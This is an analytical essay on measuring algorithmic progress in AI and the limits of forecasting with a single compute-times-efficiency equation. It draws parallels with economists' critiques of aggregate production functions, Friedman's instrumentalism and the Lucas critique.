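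A critic objected to Scher's whole estimate because it included Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both were widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make any later model of similar quality look like a great advance. Scher reran the analysis without these two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that their original claim was wrong, but thought the change in the average was still large for two data points.

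Other objections are harder to test. Newer models are more likely to have been trained specifically for the benchmarks and to have the questions in their training data. Many are also reasoning models, which use more compute when answering, so part of the apparent saving in training compute is a shift to inference. If an efficient closed model is missing from the data because its training compute hasn't been estimated, a later open model could also look like the first to reach that capability level with so little training compute.

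The two sides nevertheless made similar predictions for the year to September 2026. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models would fall 20-fold, and the critic, using Scher's data, predicted a 13-fold fall.

Their estimates do not contradict the figure of 3, because that figure covers only pre-training. Catch-up can also be much faster than progress at the frontier. A laboratory can reproduce existing capability with relatively little compute by distilling a stronger model, but distillation alone does not help the leading developer exceed its own best model. The catch-up rate is therefore useful for forecasting how soon a second laboratory can match today's best system, while forecasting the best system itself requires a different rate. Nobody can observe that rate directly, because it depends on what old methods would have achieved with today's compute.

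### Do the gains depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find which innovations could account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time. The researchers started with a modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They put back older components and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. The newer function inside each layer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and the newer way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal values. Different learning rate schedules made almost no difference.

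Multiplying the separate gains from four components gives a predicted combined gain of 3.55, but reverting all four together lost only a factor of 1.33. An old component may fit badly in a modern network and do more harm there than in its original design. Combining separately measured improvements can therefore exaggerate total progress.

The researchers then tested whether the gains change with scale. They trained modern transformers, transformers with the four older components, and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading type of language model before the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can connect any two tokens in a passage directly. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

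With an irreducible loss of 1.9 subtracted, the modern transformer's loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−0.067). A transformer with older components had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern one's. The newer components therefore save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale tested, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

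The fitted exponents imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. At equal loss, the LSTM's compute to the power 0.067 is proportional to the transformer's to the power 0.093, so the LSTM's compute is proportional to the transformer's to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, so it grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39. In the paper's fits, this ratio was 7.9 at one loss level and 29 at a lower one.

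The change known as Chinchilla rebalancing also mattered more at large scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model, so that 100 times the compute would mean about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that both should grow about 10 times. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's scaling law to calculate the benefit of this change and did not test it by experiment. They also assumed that developers had followed the two recommendations, which is uncertain for many models.

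Extending the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale they used for 2023, produced this reconstruction:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (rebalancing) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The researchers compared the factors' logarithms because the factors multiply. The first two multiply to about 1,309, and the logarithm of that number is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360. They therefore claim that two changes account for 88% of the log-efficiency gains.

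That share applies to the paper's own total of 3,360, which omits data and tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Multiplying by the paper's rough literature estimates of 3 for data and 1.68 for tokenisers would raise the total to about 17,000, near the earlier study's 22,000, and reduce the share to 74%. Over eleven years, 3,360 corresponds to 2.1 times a year. The paper compares this with 2.83 times a year for the earlier study, but 22,000 over the same eleven years is only about 2.5 times a year, so the gap in annual rates is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests.

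A transformer of 29 million parameters trained on 40 tokens per parameter uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation extends nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two algorithmic changes still account for most of the gain in every case the researchers tried. Better tuning of the LSTM might narrow the gap between the exponents, since few people have studied how to scale LSTMs.

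The growing advantage at small scale is well supported, but estimating its size at the frontier requires assuming that two straight lines continue far beyond the data. This evidence is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues suggest when they say the paper shows "conclusively" that the usual model of algorithmic progress is misspecified. Anson Ho gives the result substantial weight but calls the extrapolation heroic. He also points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which gains from scale alone would not explain.

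### The choice of baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method the researcher uses as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers trained on increasing amounts of compute. All of them use the same mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token, so the algorithm never changes. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM still grows by about 63% a year, because the models get bigger and the transformer's lead widens with size. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

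This undermines effective compute as a single quantity, which works only if a method that doubles efficiency for one developer doubles it for all of them. If the gain grows with scale, a small laboratory and a large one get different efficiencies from the same methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade's progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold. A forecast that applies the frontier rate to small laboratories would then give too early a date for when they gain dangerous capabilities.

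### Two models with the same past

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show how the difference could affect forecasts. Their first model is the common equation, Y = A × C, in which better methods multiply compute at every scale. Their second is a deliberately extreme case of dependence on scale:

Y = min(A, C) × C

Here min(A, C) means the smaller of A and C. Better algorithms help only while A is below C. Once A reaches C, capability stays at C × C until the developer gets more compute.

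Suppose A and C (compute) both start at 1. A triples every year, and C quadruples every year until the end of year 2, then stops growing.

| Year | Compute C | Algorithms A | Y = A × C | Y = min(A, C) × C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 16 | 27 | 432 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 1,296 | 256 |
| 5 | 16 | 243 | 3,888 | 256 |

The two models match exactly for the first two years. Dividing Y by C gives the same residual in both, so no amount of data from those years could show which is right. By year 5, their predictions differ by a factor of 15. The timing of the plateau depends on how far A was below C when compute stopped growing, and a version with a higher ceiling would fit the early years equally well.

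In the second model, if good algorithms had been plentiful from the start, so that A was always above C, then Y would equal C × C and the residual Y/C would be C itself. An analyst would report algorithmic progress of a factor of 4 a year, even though only compute had grown. The LSTM comparison resembles this case, since much of the measured gain comes from using one invention at increasing scale.

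Real progress presumably lies somewhere between the two models. Researchers find some methods that help at every scale, and the transformer's existing advantage would not disappear if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that past progress may have favoured large scales because compute was growing. Developers had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed budget. If compute became scarce, they might look for such methods, and a residual measured while compute was growing would be a poor guide to how well they would do.

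### Is it mostly better data?

Part of the residual may come from better data rather than better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would imply a nearly millionfold gain in efficiency. Anson Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in network design explain so much. In his Epoch AI post, he attributes much of the gain to data, following an argument by Beren Millidge. Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web text, but they now select, rewrite and generate material for the tasks they want models to perform, and some spend billions of dollars on data.

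Distillation shows how large the effect can be. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate an earlier model called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of BERT's training compute. This is a more than thirtyfold gain if we count only the compute used to train DistilBERT itself.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while the newest was about 10 times as efficient. That comparison covered ordinary web text, so it provides little evidence about synthetic data or the practice tasks that developers now build for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its attempts. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find rapid progress, so data may not explain all of the residual either.

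Gains from data may follow a different course from gains in method. Filtering web text could be a one-time improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, but developers may be able to keep producing better post-training data. Those later gains could continue after compute growth slows, if they don't also depend on scale. They might instead slow because of the cost of data, which the common equation omits.

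### Carrying one rate forward

If a forecaster raises the rate of algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year and changes nothing else, the forecast date moves earlier, but the shift is often unjustified. In the earlier example, with compute growing fourfold a year, the change cuts the wait for a milestone at 10,000 times today's effective compute from 3.7 years to 2.5. But the higher rate also means that effective compute grew 40-fold a year in the past instead of 12-fold, while capability rose no faster than it did. Each tenfold rise in effective compute must therefore have added about a third less capability, so reaching the milestone takes more effective compute than first assumed. After that correction, the wait is again 3.7 years.

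Errors in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress may largely cancel out as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate, but they matter once that growth slows. In the second model of Cunningham and colleagues, once compute is the limit, the yearly growth factor for capability is the square of the one for compute. If compute only doubles each year, capability rises fourfold and the original milestone takes 6.6 years to reach, compared with 5.1 under the first model. If compute stops growing, the milestone takes 8.4 years under the first model and is never reached under the second.

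Whitfill and colleagues also predict that a compute slowdown would slow algorithmic progress, because it would limit experiments. In Cunningham and colleagues' second model, progress would slow because developers would lack the training compute to benefit from methods that may already exist. Both effects could operate together, and neither would show up clearly in data from a period when training and experimental compute were growing steadily.

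## Can an aggregate function fit well when it describes no real process?

Economists faced this question long before AI forecasters did. They commonly describe the output of a whole economy with one equation, which fits historical data closely even though theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any such equation exists. Critics have used simulated economies and simple algebra to explain the close fit, and both explanations are relevant to the equation commonly used for AI.

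### The Cobb-Douglas function

In 1928, Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas proposed an equation for American output that economists still use:

V = A × K^s × L^(1−s)

V is output, K is capital, L is labour (not loss, as in a scaling law) and A is the level of technology. Cobb and Douglas suggested a value of one quarter for s. With that value, 10% more labour alone raises output by about 7.4%, while 10% more of both capital and labour raises it by 10%.

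The exponents also predict how workers and owners divide the income. If competition leads employers to pay workers their marginal product, the extra output that one more worker adds, wages make up a fraction 1 − s of output. Douglas found that labour's share of income was about three quarters, and he took the match as evidence for this theory of wages.

### Why firms do not add up to one function

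Suppose two firms each have 100 workers and 100 machines. Output is K^0.4 × L^0.6 in the first firm and K^0.1 × L^0.9 in the second, where K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers, so each produces 100 units. If 50 of the second firm's machines moved to the first, the firms would produce 118 and 93 units, or 211 in total. The economy has 200 workers and 200 machines in both cases but produces different amounts, so no function of the totals alone can give the right output, a difficulty known as the aggregation problem.

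It would disappear in this example if owners always moved machines and workers to where they added the most output, because total output would then be the largest that the total machines and workers allow. But machines are often tied to one firm, and they differ in kind. Forklifts and factory floor space have no common physical unit, so economists add their money values.

Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, spent years working out when firms' production functions add up to an aggregate one. For example, if each firm's capital is fixed, labour moves freely and returns to scale are constant, they add up only if the firms' technologies are identical except for how much each unit of capital counts for, as if one firm's machine were worth two of another's. In a later summary, quoted by Felipe and McCombie (2025) in *The Aggregate Production Function*, Fisher said an aggregate function was unlikely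 to exist without constant returns. Even with constant returns, the conditions are so strict that he called its existence "a non-event", and the difficulty applies to labour and output as well as to capital.

Fisher also rejected the argument that aggregate functions are useful approximations. He accepted that one might appear to fit over a limited range of data. But it would approximate the underlying technology well only if the economy came close to meeting the strict conditions, and he saw no reason to expect that.

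### Economies built to break the function

Fitted Cobb-Douglas functions nevertheless worked well in many studies. To find out why, Fisher (1970; journal version 1971), in *Aggregate production functions and the explanation of wages*, simulated economies in which he knew no aggregate function existed.

Each economy had two, four or eight firms and ran for 20 years. All the firms made the same product, but each had its own Cobb-Douglas production function, with labour exponents spread between 0.7 and 0.8 or between 0.6 and 0.9. Workers moved between firms until wages were equal, but each firm had its own kind of machine, which could not move to another firm. In some runs technology changed while the stock of machines stayed fixed, and in others the stock changed while technology stayed fixed.

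Fisher got a single figure for capital by weighting each firm's machines by the average profit they earned over the 20 years. He then added up the firms' output and labour and fitted one Cobb-Douglas function to the totals. He did this nearly a thousand times, although later accounts of the number range from 830 to 1,010.

*On Accounting Identities, Simulation Experiments and Aggregate Production Functions* (Felipe and McCombie, 2009) reports that the fitted functions generally had an R² of about 0.99, meaning they accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output measure. To Fisher's surprise, the functions also predicted wages well as long as labour's share of income stayed roughly constant. In the table of results reprinted in *Production Functions Behaving Badly* (Fredholm, 2009), 400 of the 467 runs in which labour's share varied least had wage errors in the two lowest bands, compared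 with none of the 96 runs in which it varied most.

A steady labour share helps a Cobb-Douglas function predict wages. By definition, the actual wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker. The predicted wage is the fitted exponent multiplied by output per worker. If the share hardly changes and the exponent is close to it, the predicted and actual wages must nearly agree. Fisher thought it far from obvious, though, that a steady share would be enough to produce good predictions.

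In his simulations, the economy seemed to have a Cobb-Douglas technology because labour's share happened to be constant. He concluded that economists had the causation backwards when they attributed the constant share to the technology.

These predictions covered the same 20 years as the data used to fit the functions, so they did not test forecasting. Felipe and McCombie acknowledge a more basic objection, that an aggregate Cobb-Douglas function might be a reasonable approximation after all because every firm in the model had one.

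### Firms with other technologies

In 1977, Fisher, Robert Solow and James Kearl simulated firms with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production functions instead of Cobb-Douglas ones. This elasticity measures how readily a firm replaces labour with capital when wages rise. It is always 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function but can take other values in a CES function. Fredholm reports that aggregate Cobb-Douglas and CES functions generally fitted the simulated totals well when the shares were stable.

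Fredholm also rebuilt Fisher's experiments and obtained similar results. The correlation coefficient was above 0.90 in 98% of 990 runs and above 0.99 in 85%. He then gave the firms CES functions with elasticities between 0.2 and 0.8 and again fitted an aggregate Cobb-Douglas function. He dropped 760 runs in which he could not equalise wages. In the remaining 3,200, the coefficient was above 0.90 in 81% and above 0.99 in 59%. The wrong function fitted less well than before, but Fredholm thought a typical researcher would still have accepted it in most runs.

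A 1982 model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter was further from standard theory. Its firms did not maximise profit, and there were always better techniques that none of them had found. Each firm knew only one technique, which needed fixed amounts of labour and capital per unit of output. It searched for a better one, by experimenting or copying other firms, only when its profit rate fell below 16%. When Nelson and Winter fitted Cobb-Douglas functions to the totals across firms, the R² was nevertheless often above 0.99, and the exponent on capital was often close to capital's share of income.

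### The accounting identity

The algebraic explanation starts from how national accounts define value added, the measure of output in most of these regressions. All value added goes to someone as wages or profits:

V = wL + rK

Here w is the average wage, r is the average rate of profit and K is the money value of the capital stock. This is an accounting identity, true by definition, so no data could contradict it.

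Small changes in the four quantities on the right change V by:

dV = L dw + w dL + K dr + r dK

Now divide both sides by V and write g for a growth rate. Capital's share of income is s = rK/V and labour's is 1 − s = wL/V, so:

g(V) = (1 − s)g(w) + s g(r) + (1 − s)g(L) + s g(K)

This still holds in any economy. If s is constant, integrating over time gives:

ln V = ln B + (1 − s) ln w + s ln r + (1 − s) ln L + s ln K

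where B is a constant. Taking exponentials of both sides gives:

V = A × K^s × L^(1−s), with A = B × w^(1−s) × r^s

This is the Cobb-Douglas function, with exponents equal to the income shares. The derivation follows Anwar Shaikh's *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, which expands a note he published in 1974. It assumes nothing about technology or competition. If wages grow by 2% a year, the profit rate stays the same and labour's share is three quarters, then A grows by 1.5% a year. An economist who believed in the production function would call this growth technical progress.

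A similar result holds when researchers compare firms in one year instead of following an economy over time. If all firms pay the same wage and earn the same rate of profit, the identity makes output per worker a straight-line function of capital per worker, and a Cobb-Douglas curve runs close to that line. Herbert Simon calculated that the curve would be wrong by less than 15% even if capital per worker varied by a factor of 25.

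### The Humbug data

Shaikh mainly criticized Solow's 1957 study of American technical progress. Solow calculated A for each year from the residual, divided output per worker by A, and plotted the result against capital per worker. The points lay almost exactly on a Cobb-Douglas curve.

Shaikh applied the same method to an invented economy. He chose its data so that a graph of output per worker against capital per worker spelled the word HUMBUG, and he used the real American profit shares from Solow's study. The fitted exponent on capital was 0.34, equal to the average profit share, and the R² was 0.993. The first few rows of his data show how this happens:

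| Year | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Calculated A | Output per worker ÷ A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1909 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 1910 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| 1911 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 1912 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| 1913 | 2.10 | 0.70 | 0.860 | 0.814 |

Output per worker falls by a quarter between 1909 and 1911 while capital per worker stays the same. The method therefore calculates that technology, A, fell by a quarter, and dividing output by A gives 0.800 again. In 1913, capital per worker rises by 5%. The method attributes to capital a rise in output of 5% multiplied by the profit share, or about 1.7%, and attributes the rest of the change in output to A. The last column therefore rises only when capital per worker does, by that percentage increase multiplied by the profit share. As long as the profit share is steady, the column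 must follow a Cobb-Douglas curve, regardless of how output changed.

### Can the fit give the wrong technology?

Felipe and McCombie argue more generally that no regression on money values can reveal the technology of an economy, because a suitable rearrangement of the accounting identity will always fit. To demonstrate this, they simulated firms whose true labour exponent, measured in physical units, was 0.25. Each firm set its price by adding a third to its wage cost per unit, which made labour's share of value added about 0.75. A regression on value added gave a labour exponent of 0.75, three times the true figure.

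Physical output cancels out when value added is calculated. Price is 1.33 times the wage bill per unit of output, so value added, which is price multiplied by quantity, is always 1.33 times the wage bill. When Felipe and McCombie replaced the physical quantities with random numbers, the regression gave the same exponents and still fitted very well. In another version, technology improved by 0.5% a year, but the standard calculation of the residual gave 1.48%.

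These results depend on a pricing rule that separates wages from the marginal product of labour. In a competitive economy with real Cobb-Douglas firms and identical exponents, the shares would match the exponents and the regression would estimate them correctly. The simulation therefore doesn't prove published estimates wrong, but it shows that a researcher with only money values could not tell whether they are.

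Sabatino (2026), in *Humbug Labor Values*, applies the argument to Shaikh, one of its main proponents. Sabatino argues that Shaikh's evidence for the labour theory of value, a high correlation between labour values and industries' sales, comes from manipulating national accounting identities.

### Does the critique always apply?

Solow replied to Shaikh in 1974 that he had never meant his calculation as a test of the aggregate function. He proposed a stricter calculation as a test, in which A has to grow at a constant rate. The function failed this test on the Humbug data, with an R² of 0.005.

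Felipe and McCombie later ran the same regression on Solow's American data. The R² was 0.97, but the coefficient on capital was −0.08 and not significantly different from zero. The linear time trend accounted for almost all of the fit, and more capital per worker appeared, if anything, to reduce output. By Solow's test, the real data also failed to support the function. Felipe and McCombie explain that wages and profit rates rise and fall with the business cycle, so a straight trend is a poor substitute for A. Shaikh, in *Nonlinear Dynamics and Pseudo-Production Functions*, found the same problem in both American and simulated data, and restored an excellent fit by choosing a suitable path for A.

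*Why do Aggregate Production Functions Work?* (Felipe and Holz, 2001) uses simulations to test how far the data can depart from the ideal conditions before the function fits poorly. Quite large variations in the income shares did little to worsen the fit of a Cobb-Douglas function with a time trend, but variation in the growth rates of wages and profits often worsened it.

They also considered whether the high R² might be spurious, since unrelated series can appear connected just because both rise over time. Holz and Felipe's working paper, *On production functions, technical progress, and time trends*, found that this was at most a secondary explanation. Fredholm's statistical tests support this. Only 5.2% of the regressions in his reconstruction of Fisher's model were at risk of this problem, so the identity remains the better explanation for most of the close fits. Both results come from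 artificial data, so the fit in any particular study of a real economy could still be spurious.

Jonathan Temple, an economist who defends careful use of aggregate functions, argued in 2006 and 2010 that the accounting identity critique works only "part-time", because it depends on special assumptions. Felipe and McCombie (2013), in *Aggregate Production Functions and the Accounting Identity Critique*, reply that it works "full time", since the identity holds in any economy, under any state of competition. Defenders of aggregate functions often argue that the identity just describes the point at which a firm with a real production function maximises its profit. Felipe and McCombie object that this assumes the function exists, which the regression was supposed to show.

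Felipe and McCombie are right that the identity always holds, but it would also hold in an economy with a true Cobb-Douglas technology, so it cannot show that no aggregate function exists. They accept this and claim only that the data cannot distinguish an economy that has such a function from one that does not. Temple's "part-time" is a better description of regressions that restrict A in advance, because these can fail, as Solow's did. The critique is strongest when researchers can keep changing the path of A until the function fits.

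### A modern version of the aggregate function

Some economists have tried to derive the aggregate function from detailed information about producers instead of fitting it to totals. In *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (2019), David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi define it as the most an efficient economy can produce from given supplies of each input. Different kinds of capital can enter separately, so the theory doesn't need a single capital total. Baqaee and Farhi then work out how the economy responds to changes in these supplies.

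How an economy responds to a change in prices depends on individual producers and on the trade between them. When wages rise, for example, some firms replace workers with machines, and buyers switch to goods that need less labour. Both effects help determine the economy's elasticity of substitution, so it can be higher or lower than the elasticity within a typical firm. It also changes as the mix of producers changes.

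This theory avoids Fisher's strict conditions because it does not require the economy to have one simple production function of total capital and total labour. It therefore does not support a curve fitted only to those totals. To use the theory, a researcher needs evidence about the separate producers and has to either assume that the economy is efficient or model its inefficiencies.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

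These economists were writing about national accounts, so applying their arguments to AI is an inference. The argument about the residual carries over almost unchanged. In the common equation, Y = F(A × C), a researcher who calculates algorithmic efficiency, A, as whatever makes the equation true can fit any history. Suppose that over four years compute, C, goes 1, 4, 16, 64, while capability, expressed in units of effective compute, goes 1, 20, 5, 300. Efficiency is then 1, 5, 0.3 and 4.7, and the equation fits perfectly, even though this history is as arbitrary as the Humbug data. Any other steadily increasing F whose range includes these scores would fit just as perfectly, with different values of A.

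Forecasters usually restrict A more than this. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, assumed that efficiency grows exponentially, which resembles the restriction that Solow imposed on the Humbug data. The equation can then fail to fit, because no constant growth rate for A could produce the erratic series above. But this is a weak test when capability and compute have both grown steadily, because a low slope for compute with fast algorithmic progress can match the same trend as a higher slope with slower progress, as the Llama estimates showed.

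The accounting identity has no counterpart in AI. Wages and profits add up to value added by definition, and when their shares are steady, this determines the exponents in advance. No definition connects the number of operations in a training run with the number of test questions the model answers correctly. A developer could double the compute and get no improvement, or a worse model. Researchers can therefore learn the slope between compute and capability only from measurements, and those measurements could have shown no relation.

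A scaling law for a fixed recipe is the clearest case of a relation that can be tested. The developer keeps the methods the same, so A is constant and nobody can adjust it afterwards to improve the fit. The law predicts a specific loss for a larger model, and a training run can show that the prediction is wrong. Experiments can also test the assumption that better methods multiply compute equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues rejected it in a small-scale comparison of transformers and LSTMs. They trained both kinds of model themselves, so they did not have to infer the efficiency gain from the equation they were testing.

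If analysts infer closed models' training compute from their test scores and then plot those scores against the inferred compute, the points will fit whatever relation the analysts used for the inference.

For trends across many laboratories, Fisher's simulations are a closer parallel than the accounting identity. His functions worked while labour's share was steady, even though the total capital stock did not determine output. Similarly, the common equation could work while compute and efficiency grow at steady rates, even if effective compute is not a real quantity with the same effect everywhere. The distribution of compute may also matter, as the distribution of machines between the two firms did. One laboratory could train a much larger model with a given number of chips than any of ten laboratories sharing them equally, so the best model's capability could change while the industry's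 total compute stayed the same.

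## Does predictive success justify using such a function?

Many economists kept using aggregate production functions after Fisher and Shaikh published their criticisms. The usual justification is that a model with false assumptions is acceptable if it predicts well. Philosophers call this view instrumentalism, because it treats a theory as a tool for prediction rather than a description of the world. Friedman (1953) made the best-known case for it in economics in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*.

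### Friedman's argument

Critics called economic theory unrealistic because it assumes, for instance, that firms maximise profit, when few managers work out the marginal costs and revenues this would require. Milton Friedman replied that no useful theory is realistic in this sense. A fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Everyone is happy to leave out eye colour, but nobody can know that it matters less than costs without checking which of the two improves predictions. Critics who ask for more realistic assumptions therefore also rely on prediction.

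Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* describes two more of the essay's examples. One is the hypothesis that the leaves on a tree calculate how to get the most sunlight. Leaves can't calculate, but Friedman found the hypothesis plausible as long as it correctly predicted where the leaves would be densest. In the other, an observer could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming the player solves complicated equations before each one.

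Picchio also sets out the argument in steps, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Applied to production functions, it runs:

1. The purpose of a model is to predict the phenomena it is meant for.
2. Therefore only evidence about those phenomena counts for or against the model.
3. The aggregate production function predicts those phenomena well.
4. Therefore economists may use it, even if its assumptions are false and no such function exists.

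Most other instrumentalists judge a theory by all its observable predictions, but Friedman judged it only by those about its intended subject.

Some scholars dispute this instrumentalist reading. Mäki argues in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that the essay is ambiguous and inconsistent enough for readers to draw several positions from it, and rereads it as a realist work. But the instrumentalist reading influenced economists most, and it is the one that bears on production functions.

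### "It works"

Felipe and McCombie think a form of Friedman's instrumentalism explains why economists still use the aggregate production function. On this view, all theories simplify drastically, and this one easily passes the test of prediction. In a 2014 article, they again attribute the function's survival to the position that "it works". Both accounts are by critics describing what their opponents believe, and users of the function seldom defend it at length.

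Solow wrote in his 1957 study that talking seriously about the aggregate production function took more than the usual "willing suspension of disbelief". He used it anyway because he considered it only a little less legitimate than other aggregates that economists already accepted. The function owed much of its reputation to the match between its exponents and the income shares. Solow once told Fisher that if Douglas had found labour's share to be 25% and capital's 75%, instead of the reverse, economists would not be discussing aggregate production functions at all.

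That match is weak evidence of predictive success. Friedman wanted predictions of things "not yet observed", and he excluded truisms. The accounting identity makes the match close to a truism when income shares are steady. Felipe and McCombie claim that anyone who knows the identity and a few long-run regularities, such as a stable rate of profit, can predict the regression results in advance. Many of the good fits therefore fail Friedman's test. The function may still predict well, but economists who cite the fits have not yet shown that it does.

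The same applies to an equation that fits past AI capability scores. Friedman himself pointed out that infinitely many hypotheses are consistent with any finite set of facts, and concluded that the choice among them must be partly arbitrary. As Picchio notes, hypotheses that give the same results for existing data can still make different predictions. For example, the two models in the appendix by Cunningham and colleagues differ only after compute stops growing, so the choice between them is arbitrary only until someone observes a slowdown.

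### When success at one task does not carry over

Friedman's essay gives an example of a model that works for one problem and fails for another. To predict how a permanent rise in the cigarette tax would affect prices, he would treat the manufacturers as perfect competitors selling an identical product, and he expected the results to be broadly correct.

The same assumption of perfect competition would have given the wrong prediction under price control in the Second World War. Costs rose, so perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes at the legal maximum price. The companies largely kept to the maximum prices but produced substantially more. Friedman suggests that each company wanted to protect its market share and its brand, and that a tax on excess profits shifted much of the cost of doing so to the government. Competition for market share determined the outcome under price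 control, although it made little difference to the effect of a tax.

Hausman uses the example of buying a used car to explain why assumptions matter even to someone who only wants good predictions. A buyer who only wants a car that drives safely, economically and comfortably still has reason to look under the bonnet, because this may reveal a fault that the road test did not. Inspection is most valuable when the buyer will drive in conditions that the test did not include. Similarly, knowing that a model's assumptions are false can alert a forecaster that it may fail in new conditions, even if it has predicted well so far.

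Friedman looked under the bonnet himself in 1968, when he criticised the Phillips curve. This curve describes an inverse relation between inflation and unemployment, which held well in the 1950s and 1960s. On the usual account, policymakers thought they could use it to buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. Friedman argued that the trade-off was temporary, because it depended on workers being slow to notice that prices had risen. Historians such as James Forder dispute parts of this account, but the economics is easy to show with an invented example:

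u = 5 − 0.5(π − π*)

Here u is the unemployment rate in per cent, π is inflation and π* is the inflation people expect. If inflation has varied around 2% for years and everyone expects 2%, the data will follow the line u = 6 − 0.5π. An economist who fits that line will predict that 6% inflation lowers unemployment to 3%.

If the government then raises inflation to 6%, unemployment falls to 3% at first. But once people expect 6%, the bracket is zero and unemployment returns to 5%. The fitted line has moved up to u = 8 − 0.5π. No backtest on the earlier data could have revealed this, because expectations never changed in those data.

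Friedman's warning proved right when inflation and unemployment rose together in the recession of 1973 to 1975. Picchio quotes two economists who rank the warning among the greatest successes of out-of-sample forecasting in macroeconomics. Friedman arrived at it by asking why the curve had worked, a question his essay had treated as unnecessary.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas turned this into a general argument about the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The equations in these models summarise how people behave, which depends partly on the policies they expect. When policy changes, their behaviour changes, and so do the fitted equations. For example, households spend less of a tax cut they expect to be temporary than of one they expect to last, so a spending equation fitted to temporary tax cuts will understate how much a permanent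 one raises spending.

Lucas accepted that these models could forecast well in the short term, but argued that short-term accuracy is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

Lucas's argument could also apply to AI developers. A laboratory divides its compute between training, experiments and serving customers based on how much it expects to have. If a government limited the size of training runs, laboratories would probably use more of their compute for inference and distillation. The old relation between training compute and capability would then no longer hold, because it partly reflected choices laboratories made when compute was growing.

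The critique does not apply to every fitted relation. If a developer trains a model with a fixed recipe on fixed data, the loss does not depend on anyone's expectations about policy. A scaling law for that recipe may still fail, but not because developers have changed their behaviour.

### Continuing a trend and cutting an input

Forecasting how capable the best model will be in two years if everything continues as before requires only a stable trend. The equation can be wrong about how much compute and methods each contribute, because such errors largely cancel out while growth is steady. The instrumentalist defence can justify this use, provided the equation has a record of success with such forecasts.

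Successful forecasts from a period of steady compute growth cannot show what would happen if that growth halved. That depends on how much of the past gain was due to compute, and on what developers would do with less of it. Predictive success could justify using the equation for this question only if the equation had already predicted the effects of earlier cuts, and the growth of training compute since 2020 has had no long interruption on which to test it.

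This matters even if nobody imposes a cut. Whitfill and colleagues forecast from spending plans that compute growth will slow from about 2028, so a forecast for 2032 already depends on the effect of a slowdown. Friedman also had the harder task in mind, since his conclusion describes economics as a set of generalisations for predicting the consequences of "changes in circumstances".

### What Friedman's defenders can reply

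Friedman's defenders can answer part of this criticism from his essay, which counts the rules for when and how to use a model as part of the hypothesis. He saw no inconsistency in treating a firm as a perfect competitor for one problem and as a monopolist for another. He also thought economists would have known in advance that the competitive model was wrong for wartime price control. On this view, if an AI equation fails after compute growth slows, the forecaster used it outside its proper range, and its success within that range still counts.

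Defenders of such a function can also ask critics for a better alternative. Every model omits nearly everything, so pointing to a false assumption proves little unless a different assumption gives better predictions over as wide a range. Fisher gave strong reasons to think that no aggregate production function exists, but his argument did not provide another way to forecast output. Even the critique of the Phillips curve won general acceptance because its prediction came true, which is the test Friedman had proposed.

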